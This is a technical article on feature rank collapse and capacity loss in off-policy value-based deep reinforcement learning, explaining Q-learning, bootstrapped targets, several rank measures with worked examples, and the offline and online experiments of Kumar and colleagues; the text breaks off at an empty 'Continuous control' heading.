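# Feature rank collapse and capacity loss in off-policy value-based deep reinforcement learning

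## Value networks, bootstrapped targets and learned features

Feature rank collapse and capacity loss are two ways a neural network can deteriorate during reinforcement learning. In feature rank collapse, the network's internal description of its inputs shrinks to a few dimensions. In capacity loss, it becomes worse at learning new functions. Researchers described both between 2020 and 2022 in off-policy value-based agents, which learn to predict future reward from a store of past experience. Researchers still dispute what causes the two declines and how reliably either one signals a failing agent.

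Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent. At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state from the environment. The agent's rule for picking actions is called a policy. Researchers usually test these agents on a set of Atari 2600 video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on seven of them. The state was the last four screen images, and the reward was +1 when the score rose, −1 when it fell, and 0 when it stayed the same. The games offered between 4 and 18 actions.

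### The Q-function

An agent should take later rewards into account, but usually with less weight than the next one. The discounted return is therefore the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

The Q-function of a policy, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best possible policy has its own Q-function, Q*. An agent that knew Q* could play perfectly by choosing the highest-valued action in every state, and value-based methods try to estimate it. They rely on an identity called the Bellman equation:

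Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state onwards.

For a small problem, an algorithm can keep a table with one entry per state and action, and apply the equation repeatedly until the entries converge to Q*. Atari has far too many possible screens for a table, so the algorithm instead uses a value network, or Q-network, which is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one predicted value per action.

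### Targets that the network helps to produce

To train the network, the algorithm turns the Bellman equation into an error to minimise. For one transition (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′), the temporal-difference loss is

L(θ) = [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

θ denotes the weights of the online network, which is being trained, and θ⁻ those of the target network, an older copy of the online network. The first two terms inside the bracket form the target, and gradient descent adjusts only θ to bring the prediction closer to it. Training on targets that contain the network's own predictions is called bootstrapping.

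Suppose an agent is playing a game with two actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It takes action a in state s, receives a reward of r = 1 and lands in s′, where the target network values the two actions at 4 and 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, of which 1 comes from the game and 4.5 from the target network's estimate. If the online network currently predicts 5 for (s, a), the error is 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25, and the update moves the prediction up towards 5.5.

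Suppose the next copy of the weights gives the better action in s′ a value of 6. The target for the same transition becomes 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, although nothing in the game or the data has changed. Errors in the value at s′ also carry over into the target for s. If the best action in s′ is actually worth 3, the correct target is 3.7, and the first target was 1.8 too high because the value it used for s′ was 2 too high. The target consists of reward alone only at the end of a game.

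This is the main difference from supervised learning, where, as Mnih and colleagues pointed out, the labels are fixed before training starts. The target network reduces the difference by holding the targets still for a while. During each such interval the online network faces an ordinary regression problem, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the whole procedure as a sequence of supervised regressions. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) copied the online network's weights to the target network every 32,000 frames. At that rate, a run of 200 million frames, a common length for Atari, goes through 6,250 sets of targets. Other agents move the target network slightly toward the online network at every update, so the targets also change slightly each time.

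### Replay, offline learning and the update-to-data ratio

Consecutive game frames are similar, so a network trained on them in order learns from heavily correlated data. Value-based agents therefore store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on small random batches from it. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions at a time. Random sampling breaks up the correlations, and each transition can be used in many updates.

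The transitions in the buffer came from older versions of the policy, which also took some random actions to explore. Off-policy learning is learning from data that a different policy gathered. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, regardless of which one the agent took. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, distinguishes general off-policy learning, in which the agent usually keeps collecting data, from offline reinforcement learning, in which it has a fixed dataset and no further interaction with the environment.

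The max in the target selects the next action with the highest predicted value, which may be one that the dataset hardly contains and whose value the network has badly overestimated. An online agent corrects such an overestimate by trying the action and getting a lower return than predicted. Offline learning removes this safeguard, so the error goes uncorrected and bootstrapping passes it on to earlier states.

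The update-to-data ratio, sometimes called the replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. The standard Atari setting is one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. With batches of 32, each transition contributes to eight updates on average before it leaves the buffer. At a ratio of 4, it would contribute to 128.

A high ratio is attractive because data are often harder to obtain than computation, but raising it can make an agent worse. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) warns of overfitting early in training, while the buffer is still small. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, successfully used a ratio far above 1 by training several Q-networks together and using the lowest prediction from a random few of them in each target. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that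 as the ratio rises, the amount of data needed to reach a given score falls along a regular curve, down to some minimum, provided that the batch size and learning rate are reduced to match. The harm from extra updates therefore depends partly on settings that many earlier experiments held constant, which matters when interpreting results that attribute the harm to the ratio itself.

### The agents in the experiments

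Most of the evidence concerns six agents. DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, is the basic design. It has a Q-network and a replay buffer, and the later version that became standard also has a target network.

DQN's targets tend to be too high because they use the maximum of several noisy estimates, which is biased upward even when the estimates are right on average. Double DQN, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), corrects this bias by using the online network to select the next action and the target network to estimate its value. In the example above, if the online network gave its highest value to the action that the target network values at 4, the target would be 4.6 instead of 5.5.

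*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduces QR-DQN, which predicts a set of quantiles of the return, whereas DQN predicts only the average. Rainbow (Hessel and colleagues) combines six extensions of DQN, including double Q-learning, a distributional prediction of the return, and targets that sum three real rewards and then add the network's estimate of the rest.

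SAC (soft actor-critic) is for continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, where there is no simple way to take a maximum over actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018) trained a second network, the actor, to choose actions that score well while staying as random as possible. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is an offline method from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the learned policy favours and raises the values of actions in the dataset.

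### Features and the final layer

The last step inside a Q-network is linear. Earlier layers turn the state into a list of numbers, the outputs of the last hidden layer, and these are the network's features, φ(s). For each action the final layer holds a list of weights, w, of the same length. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s)

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) instead writes φ(s, a), which also covers networks that take the action as an input. In its Atari experiments, φ has 512 entries. The feature matrix stacks the features of many sampled states, or state-action pairs, one per row.

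The values that the final layer can assign to states depend on how their feature rows differ. For example, if states A and B have the features φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1), the weights (3, 7) give A the value 3 and B the value 7, and other weights can give any other pair of values. If both states have the features (1, 0), they get equal values whatever the weights are.

Trained networks mostly fall between these extremes. Let φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (1, 0.1). Values of 3 and 7 are still possible, but only with the weights (3, 40), so a small change in the second feature now has a large effect on the value of B. Learning also gets harder. A gradient step on the final layer that raises the value of A changes the value of B in proportion to the dot product φ(A) · φ(B). That product is 0 in the first case, so the value of B does not change. Here it is 1, so the value of B rises by as much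 as the value of A. This generalisation is useful if A and B should have similar values, but otherwise each correction to one disturbs the other.

The same holds for larger matrices. If the features of a thousand states all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the final layer can set values independently for at most ten states, and those values determine the values of the other 990. Further training of the earlier layers can still separate the states' features, but it may fail.

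### Singular values

The singular values of a matrix indicate how many directions its rows effectively span. If each row holds one state's features, it can be drawn as an arrow from the origin in a space with one axis per feature. The first singular value is the square root of the sum of the arrows' squared lengths along a single direction, chosen to make that sum as large as possible. The second is the same quantity for the best direction at right angles to the first, and each later one uses the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until none remain.

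For φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1), the singular values are both 1 because the two vectors cover both directions equally. They are about 1.42 and 0.07 for (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and about 1.41 and 0 for two identical rows of (1, 0).

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. The pair with values of 1.42 and 0.07 therefore has full rank, although it has almost no variation in its second direction. Features from a real network almost always vary slightly in many directions, so researchers count only the singular values that are large enough to matter, using several different criteria.

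### Two observations about value networks

Kumar and colleagues tracked the singular values of the feature matrix while value networks trained. After an initial period of learning, the number of singular values that made up nearly all of their sum fell, and it fell further with more gradient updates. Two years later Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, saved copies of agents' networks at different points in training and gave each copy the same limited budget to learn a new, random target function. In most games the later copies did modestly worse. In 2024 Moalla, Miele and colleagues, in *No Representation, No Trust*, reported both problems in PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy directly on fresh data, so neither is limited to off-policy value networks.

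Supervised training with fixed labels tends to give similar features to inputs with similar labels, which often helps the network on new examples of the same task. A value network's targets, however, change whenever the target network does, and they can change sharply when the agent discovers a new source of reward. For example, two rooms in a game may both have target values near zero for millions of frames, so the network can give them the same features without increasing its error. If the agent then finds that one room leads to a large reward, the network has to learn features that distinguish them.

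A value network's current predictions do not show whether it can still learn new targets. Lyle and colleagues compare two networks that both output zero for every state. In the first, the final layer's weights are zero but the features are intact, so the first nonzero target produces a useful gradient. In the second, every hidden unit is stuck at zero. The units are rectifiers, which output zero for any negative input and pass back no gradient when they do, so the second network can barely learn.

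## How the rank of features is measured

A rank measure summarizes the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d of the n × d feature matrix Φ as a single number. The result depends mostly on how the measure treats small singular values. Researchers have used at least six measures, and their results on the same matrix can differ by a factor of several hundred.

### srank

Kumar and colleagues count how many singular values it takes to reach 99% of their total:

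srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.01

If a matrix of 512 features has 512 equal singular values, its srank is 507. If the network maps all its inputs into a low-dimensional subspace, a few singular values make up nearly the whole sum and srank is small.

The 99% rule comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019). In *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, they applied it to a different matrix, a 1,000 × 100 table of Q-values, and squared the singular values before adding them up. The table's rank dropped fast as they applied the Bellman equation repeatedly, and the final table had low rank. They considered the low rank useful because it lets an algorithm compute some of the entries and fill in the rest.

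Kumar and colleagues applied the same rule to features, but without squaring the singular values, and they consider a low rank harmful there. This is compatible with the earlier view of low rank in Q-values, because a table of Q-values, whose rank cannot exceed the number of actions, records one set of values, whereas the features must support the current values and every later set the final layer will need to fit.

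### Feature rank

Lyle and colleagues count the singular values above a fixed cutoff, after dividing the matrix by the square root of the sample size:

feature rank(Φ) = the number of singular values of Φ/√n that exceed ε, with ε = 0.01

Each singular value of the feature matrix is the square root of a sum over its rows, one for each sampled state. If a sample contained every state four times instead of once, each singular value would double, even though the network had not changed. Dividing by √n, where n is the number of sampled states, turns the sum into an average, so a scaled singular value gives the typical size of the features along one direction. Lyle and colleagues prove that the number of scaled singular values above the cutoff converges to a fixed number as the sample grows, unless one of the limiting values equals the cutoff.

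They did not divide by the largest singular value because they wanted to detect features that all shrink towards zero together. They intend feature rank to show how easily the network can tell states apart by updating only its final layer, and this depends on the size of the features. If all the features become 1,000 times smaller, the final layer can still produce the same values with weights 1,000 times larger, but reaching those weights takes much longer. Each plain gradient step changes the values a million times less, because the change in the weights is proportional to the features and is then multiplied by the features again to produce the change in the values. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts step sizes to the recent size of the gradients, reduces the slowdown to a factor of roughly 1,000.

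The drawback is that the 0.01 cutoff is arbitrary. If one network's features are ten times larger than another's because of its architecture or initial weights, the same cutoff is ten times more lenient for it.

### Entropy rank and stable rank

The entropy rank has no cutoff. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007, in signal processing, under the name "effective rank". It treats each singular value's share of the total as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy:

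entropy rank(Φ) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_d)

The entropy rank is 10 when there are ten equal nonzero singular values and 1 when there is only one. If the ten values are uneven, it falls between 1 and 10 and is usually not a whole number. The entropy rank therefore changes smoothly during training, whereas srank and feature rank change only by whole numbers.

The stable rank compares the whole spectrum with its largest member:

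stable rank(Φ) = (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / σ₁²

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, attribute the stable rank to a 2007 paper by Rudelson and Vershynin. They tracked both the stable rank and the entropy rank in supervised networks because the two respond to different parts of the spectrum. The stable rank measures how much a single direction dominates, and when the other directions are small, it is nearly unaffected by how they are distributed. The entropy rank reflects how many directions hold a meaningful share of the spectrum, so it can stay well above 1 even when one direction is much larger than any other.

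### A worked example

Suppose a feature matrix has five nonzero singular values, which are 8, 1.5, 0.42, 0.075 and 0.005 after division by √n. They add up to 10. The first makes up 80% of the total, the first two 95% and the first three 99.2%, so srank is 3. Four of them exceed 0.01, so feature rank is 4. The shares 0.8, 0.15, 0.042, 0.0075 and 0.0005 have an entropy of about 0.637, whose exponential is 1.89. The squares add up to 66.43, and dividing by 8² = 64 gives a stable rank of 1.04. Under the squared rule of Yang and colleagues, the first value makes up 96.3% of the sum of squares and the first two 99.7%, so the rank is 2.

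The table's second column of results shows what happens when every singular value is divided by 1,000, and the third shows what happens when only the largest is multiplied by 100. The last column is for a separate spectrum, with one singular value of 10 and 500 singular values of 0.02.

| Measure | Original | All ÷ 1,000 | Largest × 100 | One of 10, 500 of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| srank | 3 | 3 | 1 | 491 |
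| 99% rule with squares | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature rank | 4 | 0 | 4 | 501 |
| Entropy rank | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.02 | 44.7 |
| Stable rank | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When all the features shrink by the same factor, only feature rank changes. The other four measures depend on ratios between singular values, which stay the same. Lyle and colleagues derive a similar result for an idealised network whose features decay to zero in the absence of rewards. Its feature rank tends to 0, but its srank tends to 1, because the slowest-decaying direction eventually accounts for nearly all of what remains. An srank of 1 could therefore mean that the features have almost vanished, or that they are large but all point the same way.

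Feature rank has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the scale of the features. If every singular value in the original spectrum grows tenfold, the smallest rises from 0.005 to 0.05 and feature rank goes up from 4 to 5, although the relative arrangement of the features does not change. Feature rank can therefore miss a loss of directions if the features grow during training.

When only the largest singular value grows, srank falls to 1 and feature rank stays at 4. The four smaller directions have not shrunk, and the final layer can still use them, but their share of the total has fallen, which can matter for training. If most states share the dominant direction, the dot products between their features are large, and updates interfere more. A fall in srank may therefore reflect a difficulty for gradient descent even if no direction has disappeared. Telling whether a direction has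 disappeared requires looking at the singular values themselves.

The last column shows how much the treatment of small values matters. The 500 small values add up to 10, as much as the large one, so srank includes most of them. Their squares add up to only 0.2, compared with 100 for the large value, so the two measures based on squares count only one direction.

The thresholds are also conventions. On the original spectrum, δ = 0.1 gives an srank of 2 and δ = 0.001 gives 4. Cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.001 give feature ranks of 3 and 5.

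None of these measures depends on the targets. Features can vary in hundreds of directions unrelated to reward, and Lyle and colleagues found that a high feature rank is not enough for an agent to make progress.

### How many states to sample

Kumar and colleagues computed srank on 2,048 transitions. Lyle and colleagues computed feature rank on 5,000 states to compare agents on a few games, 50,000 for Rainbow on all 57 Atari games, and 1,000 for the networks in their target-fitting experiments.

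A small sample can miss rare states. If one kind of state makes up one in 5,000 entries in the replay buffer, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 2,048 has a 66% chance. A sample of 50,000 will almost certainly contain some. States around a newly discovered source of reward start out rare, and a researcher may especially want to know whether the network can distinguish them.

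Even with unlimited data, the cutoff excludes some directions because too few states have a component along them. Suppose a fraction f of states have a feature component of length 1 along a direction, and all other states have none. The scaled singular value for that direction is √f, which exceeds the 0.01 cutoff only if f is greater than 1 in 10,000.

Small samples also make a spectrum look more uneven than it is. Suppose 512 features vary independently around zero with equal strength. With unlimited data, all the scaled singular values would equal 1. With 1,000 samples they range from about 0.28 to 1.72, and with 50,000 from about 0.90 to 1.10. This spread lowers srank and entropy rank somewhat, even though the network is the same.

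The cutoff used for the 57-game results is also uncertain. Lyle and colleagues describe counting the singular values above 0.01 for 50,000 states, but they don't mention the division by √n. They may have omitted it only from the description. If they also omitted it from the calculation, the effective cutoff was 0.01/√50,000, or about 0.000045. The spectrum that shrank by a factor of 1,000 would then have a feature rank of 4 instead of 0, and the measure would miss most of the shrinkage that its authors designed it to catch. The levels of feature rank in these results therefore can't be safely compared with those from the smaller samples.

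### Which states to sample

Kumar and colleagues sampled states from the training data, which is the dataset in offline learning and the replay buffer in online learning. Lyle and colleagues sampled from the replay buffer saved with each copy of the network. In both groups' online experiments, the sample changes along with the agent, so a rank curve reflects changes in both the network and the sampled states.

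An improving agent usually reaches more varied states. Lyle and colleagues point out that this would tend to raise the rank if the features stayed fixed, which makes a fall in rank more striking. If an agent gets stuck in one part of a game, its buffer fills with similar states, and the rank can fall because of this failure. The problem is greater in PPO, where Moalla and colleagues computed rank only on data from the current policy, so no older experience diluted the change.

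Researchers can measure rank on the same sample throughout training, so that any change in rank must come from the network. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, measured the entropy rank of SAC's value networks on a fixed, held-out batch of 2,048 state-action pairs. However, a fixed batch may contain few of the states that a better policy visits later.

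The measured rank also depends on whether the network takes actions as input. SAC's value network does, so two state-action pairs with the same state can have different features, and the variety of actions in the sample contributes to the rank.

### Centring

The formulas of Kumar and colleagues and of Lyle and colleagues use the feature matrix without centring it. Centring, which subtracts the average row from every row, can change the measured rank a lot because rectifiers never output negative numbers. Any unit that is active on some inputs therefore has a positive average, so the features of different states tend to share a common component, which centring removes.

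For example, suppose the features vary around zero in 100 directions, with a scaled singular value of 1 in each, so that a typical feature vector has a length of about 10. Adding the same vector of length 10, at right angles to all 100 directions, to the features of every state lowers the stable rank from 100 to 2 and the entropy rank from 100 to 89. It also raises srank from 99 to 100 and feature rank from 100 to 101. Centring the features would undo all four changes.

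Adding the same vector to every state's features changes every state's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether the final layer can tell states apart. This is a reason to centre the features before measuring their rank. However, the shared vector also raises the dot products between states' features, which increases interference between updates. The centred rank better measures which differences between states the features can express, while the uncentred spectrum retains information about how easily gradient descent can use those differences.

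### The limit set by dead units

A dead unit, which outputs zero on every sampled input, produces a column of zeros in the feature matrix. The rank therefore cannot exceed the number of units that aren't dead, whichever measure a researcher uses. A layer of 512 units with 400 dead has a rank of at most 112.

Bu and colleagues trained value networks with 2,048 units in the last hidden layer on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. By the end of short training runs, about 77% of these units were dead on the held-out batch, so the rank could be at most about 470. A reader given only the rank cannot tell whether it fell because units switched off or because the remaining units became more alike. Reporting the number of live units as well lets the reader distinguish these causes.

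Dormant units set no such limit, because a unit with a very small average output can still add a direction, and feature rank counts that direction if its scaled singular value is above 0.01.

### Where the fall begins

Whether feature rank has fallen depends on the starting point. An untrained network often has a high rank because its random weights spread the inputs over many directions, and some of that rank is lost as soon as training begins. The decline that Kumar and colleagues reported starts only after this early phase. In the 57-game experiment, Lyle and colleagues saved the networks every 10 million frames and reported that rank declined in most games after the first saved copy. They also found that in games with frequent rewards, feature rank often rises sharply early in training, so comparing against the untrained network could understate the later fall or even show a rise.

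In continuous control, the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Bu and colleagues trained SAC on five simulated bodies at update-to-data ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In 204 of 234 runs, the value network's entropy rank was highest before training. They calculated the fall in rank both from the overall peak and from the peak after learning began. The table shows the range of median falls across the four ratios.

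| Task | Fall from the overall peak | Fall from the peak after learning began |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 59–69% | 5–10% |
| Walker2d | 72–85% | 14–43% |
| Ant | 87–100% | 61–96% |
| Hopper | 10–44% | 1% |
| Humanoid | 1–19% | 1–17% |

In HalfCheetah, nearly all of the fall in rank happened at the start of training. In one set of runs at a ratio of 16, the median entropy rank dropped from about 415 before training to 120 at the first measurement after training began. The researchers had added a rule to reset the value network if its rank fell below 60% of its peak after learning began, but the rank stayed at 73% of that peak or higher, so no reset occurred. Measured from the untrained network, however, the same task met their rank criterion for collapse at every ratio. In Ant, the rank fell substantially from either starting point.

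The later peak in rank is the better baseline for testing the claim that continued training erodes features the network has already learned. Comparing against the untrained network instead shows how much of its original variety of features the network has kept for fitting new targets.

### Recent practice and comparisons

The 2026 papers use different measures. Bu and colleagues use the entropy rank. Gowda and Mittal use both the entropy rank and the stable rank. They mainly report the lowest value across all layers because they argue that the layer with the lowest rank limits the whole network. They also report the rank near the output so that readers can compare it with earlier work.

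Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in small grid worlds and tracked the entropy rank, srank and the participation ratio. The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix and each is the variance along one direction. Computing a covariance matrix normally involves subtracting each feature's mean. If the features in the worked example already averaged zero, their participation ratio would be about 1.08. They measured rank both in the encoding of a single observation and in the output of the network's memory, so they could tell whether a collapse occurred in the encoding or the memory.

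Some papers use the same name for different measures. Kumar and colleagues use "effective rank" for srank, while Bu and colleagues use it for the entropy rank. Gowda and Mittal use "srank" for the stable rank. Moalla and colleagues use "feature rank" for the 99% rule with squares. In the worked example, this rule gives 2, while the measure of Lyle and colleagues gives 4.

Moalla and colleagues also compared several rank measures directly, in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. The values differed considerably, but the measures tended to rise and fall together. This supports interpreting a rise or fall in rank in much the same way whichever measure a paper uses, but it does not justify assuming that a particular value, such as 50, means the same thing in different papers. The comparison covers only PPO, an on-policy method, and the worked example shows that the measures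 can disagree when features vanish or one feature direction grows much faster than the rest.

Gowda and Mittal found that the stable rank and the entropy rank often disagree in practice. They trained 4,084 small supervised networks, and in 2,151 of them the stable rank became very low and did not substantially recover. In 1,045 of these, the entropy rank still ended above 1.5, and 41% of this group reached the strictest accuracy target. The other 1,106 were close to one-dimensional on both measures and almost never learned the task, with 0.9% reaching the same target. The stable rank alone would not have separated these two groups.

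## The fall in rank under bootstrapped training

In a paper released in 2020 and presented at ICLR in 2021, Kumar and colleagues investigated why value-based agents often get worse when they train more on the data they already have. They tracked srank during training in offline and online agents, and called its fall implicit under-parameterization because a network with hundreds of features comes to behave like a much smaller one, even though it keeps all its units.

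### Offline agents

The Atari experiments used DQN Replay, a dataset that contains, for each game, the 50 million transitions a DQN agent went through as it learned to play, so the data include both poor and skilled play. Most of the experiments trained a new DQN on a random 5% of a game's transitions, or 2.5 million, with no access to the game. The games were Asterix, Breakout, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest, with five runs per game.

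After an early period of learning, srank fell, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 features. The agents' scores usually peaked around when srank began to fall, then declined with it. Because the dataset never changed, the fall must have come from the networks rather than from a change in the sampled states.

A standard offline run trained these networks for 500 iterations of 62,500 updates, about 31 million in total. With batches of 32, each transition contributed to about 400 updates on average, compared with eight for an online agent at the usual setting. The target network changed every 2,000 updates, so a run went through more than 15,000 sets of targets.

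Kumar and colleagues also plotted the singular values. On Atari, the largest grew much faster than the rest and ended up orders of magnitude above the smallest. Growth in the largest values alone can lower srank, as in the earlier worked example, so an srank of 20 doesn't show that the other 492 directions have disappeared.

The fall in rank also appeared outside Atari. When SAC was trained offline on three tasks from Gym, a toolkit that includes simulated robots, using a random 20% of the data an online SAC agent had stored, both srank and returns fell.

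Another experiment used a gridworld, a 16 × 16 maze with random walls and a fixed goal, which is small enough for a table-based algorithm to compute Q* exactly. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned by fitted Q-iteration. This algorithm uses the current network to compute targets for the stored transitions, trains on those targets for a set number of gradient steps, and then repeats with new targets. srank fell here as well, and it fell further with 200 gradient steps per set of targets than with 10.

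### Two checks on the offline data

Distribution mismatch, the gap between the actions in the data and those the learned policy prefers, is not necessary for the fall in rank. Offline DQN tends to overestimate the values of actions that are rare in the dataset, which could have caused the fall. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with CQL, whose penalty lowers the values of such actions. Both srank and scores still declined in much the same way on the five Atari games, and also on three Gym tasks.

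Limited data coverage alone cannot explain the collapse. A dataset of 2.5 million transitions might cover too few of a game's situations, but srank still collapsed when DQN was trained on 20% of the replay data, which is four times as much.

This check is less informative about heavy reuse of the data. The runs on the larger dataset lasted 1,000 iterations, so each transition still contributed to about 200 updates, 25 times as many as in standard online training. An agent trained on four times the data with the usual amount of reuse might have behaved differently.

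### More updates per environment step

In online training, Kumar and colleagues varied data reuse directly by raising DQN's update-to-data ratio from the usual 0.25, in some runs to 8. On the same five games, srank fell earlier and more steeply at higher ratios, and the agents scored worse. With fewer updates per step, srank could rise during training.

Rainbow showed the same pattern on 16 games. Its multi-step targets and distributional predictions did not prevent the fall in rank, nor did its prioritised replay, which draws some transitions from the buffer more often than others.

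An agent with a higher ratio of gradient updates to environment steps has made more updates after the same number of steps, and this alone might explain its lower srank. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted srank against the number of gradient updates. In four of the five games, agents with higher ratios still had lower srank after the same number of updates.

At that point, an agent with a ratio of 8 has collected an eighth as much data as one with a ratio of 1. Kumar and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to this more static dataset. Their explanation fits the offline results, where the data do not change. It also means the online experiments cannot separate the effect of bootstrapped updates from that of training on less varied experience.

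### Isolating bootstrapping

All of these agents bootstrapped, so comparing them cannot show whether bootstrapping caused the fall in rank. The table lists further experiments in which Kumar and colleagues changed how the targets were computed.

| Training targets | Tested on | Contain the network's predictions? | Change during training? | srank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Gridworld, Atari | Yes | Yes | Falls |
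| Bootstrapped values of a fixed policy | Gridworld, Atari | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Exact values of the current policy | Gridworld | No | Yes | Little or no fall, and a rise with longer training |
| Exact optimal values, Q* | Gridworld | No | No | Stays much higher |
| Monte Carlo returns | Atari | No | No | Rises, then levels off |

Training on Q* is ordinary supervised regression, and srank stayed high under it, so neither the network's architecture nor gradient descent on gridworld data can by itself explain the fall. But unlike a bootstrapped target, Q* contains none of the network's predictions and never changes.

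The experiment with the current policy's exact values separates these two differences. At each stage, the researchers trained the network on the policy's true value function, which they computed using a table. These targets changed whenever the policy changed, but they did not include the network's prediction errors. srank did not fall significantly, so changing targets were not enough to cause the collapse in the gridworld.

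Q-learning also takes a maximum in its target, which pushes the values upward, and its policy shifts as the values change. Kumar and colleagues removed both by evaluating a fixed policy. The target then uses the average value of the next actions under that policy, and the true values stay the same throughout training. The srank still fell in the gridworld and on the five Atari games, with the 5% and the 20% datasets, so neither the maximum nor the shifting policy is necessary for the fall.

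The most direct test on Atari used Monte Carlo returns as targets. The target for each transition was the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it in the data, so it did not depend on the network's estimates. With these targets, srank rose and then stabilised on all five games.

This comparison changes more than the bootstrapping, which Kumar and colleagues describe as the only difference. Monte Carlo returns are also fixed, and noisier than bootstrapped targets. Two visits to almost the same screen can lead to very different scores, and a network that fits such differences may need more feature directions. Some of the gap in srank could therefore come from noise in the returns. The exact values in the gridworld also prevented the collapse, and they contain no such noise, which strengthens the case that bootstrapping matters.

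The last control tested whether the collapse depended on the weights' history. A network might lose rank because of damage that builds up from poor initial weights or from training on thousands of different targets. In the gridworld, Kumar and colleagues gave the network new random weights at the start of every fitting iteration, but the rank still collapsed.

Because each network starts from new weights, an earlier network can influence a later one only through the targets it produces and the data it helps to collect. Dead units, for instance, cannot carry over. The gridworld result therefore differs from the capacity loss that Lyle, Rowland and Dabney later measured, which is a property of weights that have already been trained. A new network can still develop low srank if the targets lead it to learn features that vary in only a few directions.

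From these controls, Kumar and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping is central to the fall in rank, and they proved theorems about simplified networks to explain how it could lower rank. The evidence is strongest in the gridworld, where they could compute exact targets. On Atari, it comes mainly from comparing training on bootstrapped targets with training on Monte Carlo returns.

### What the remaining features can fit

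A fall in srank matters less if the remaining features can still represent the right values. Kumar and colleagues could check this in the gridworld because they knew Q*. At different points in training, they fitted the final-layer weights to Q* as closely as the network's features allowed and measured the remaining error.

For example, if two cells with optimal values of 3 and 7 have the same features, the best any final layer can do is predict 5 for both, with an error of 2 each. The test therefore measures what the features can express, regardless of how well the network's own final layer has learned.

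The error rose steadily as srank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could not predict Q* at all. This is better evidence of harm than the fall in srank alone, because it shows that the features had lost distinctions that the optimal values require. It does not show that the network could no longer recover those distinctions, because the test holds the features fixed. Target-fitting error instead measures what the network can learn when all its layers train.

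The fall in rank also depended on the input to the network. In the standard gridworld, each cell had a random input vector, smoothed so that neighbouring cells looked similar. Kumar and colleagues also tried one-hot inputs, in which each cell has its own input unit and no two cells look alike. With these inputs, srank ended only about 5 below that of a network trained on Q*. The error in fitting Q* fell during training, and the agent learned a good policy.

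This is consistent with the idea that features remain useful when their rank does not collapse. But one-hot inputs also make cells easier to tell apart, so they could have improved the fit and kept srank high without one causing the other.

The researchers did not know Q* for Atari, so they measured the temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's predictions and its own bootstrapped targets. On Seaquest, this error rose as srank fell and was higher at higher update-to-data ratios, and the agent's score stopped improving. Results on the other games were broadly similar, although the error was often, but not always, higher where srank had fallen more.

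Temporal-difference error is a less reliable guide than the linear fit in the gridworld, because it scales with the values. If the predictions and rewards doubled, the error would double too, even though the features could represent the values just as well. An agent that increasingly overestimates its returns can therefore show a rising error for reasons unrelated to rank. The targets also differ between agents, so two networks with the same error may be fitting targets of different difficulty.

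Kumar and colleagues wrote that under-parameterization, their term for this loss of rank, was "strongly associated" with poor performance, but they did not claim it was the only problem in deep Q-learning. They also tested a penalty meant to keep rank high. It improved offline scores in most games, but they did not think it addressed the root cause.

### Continuous control

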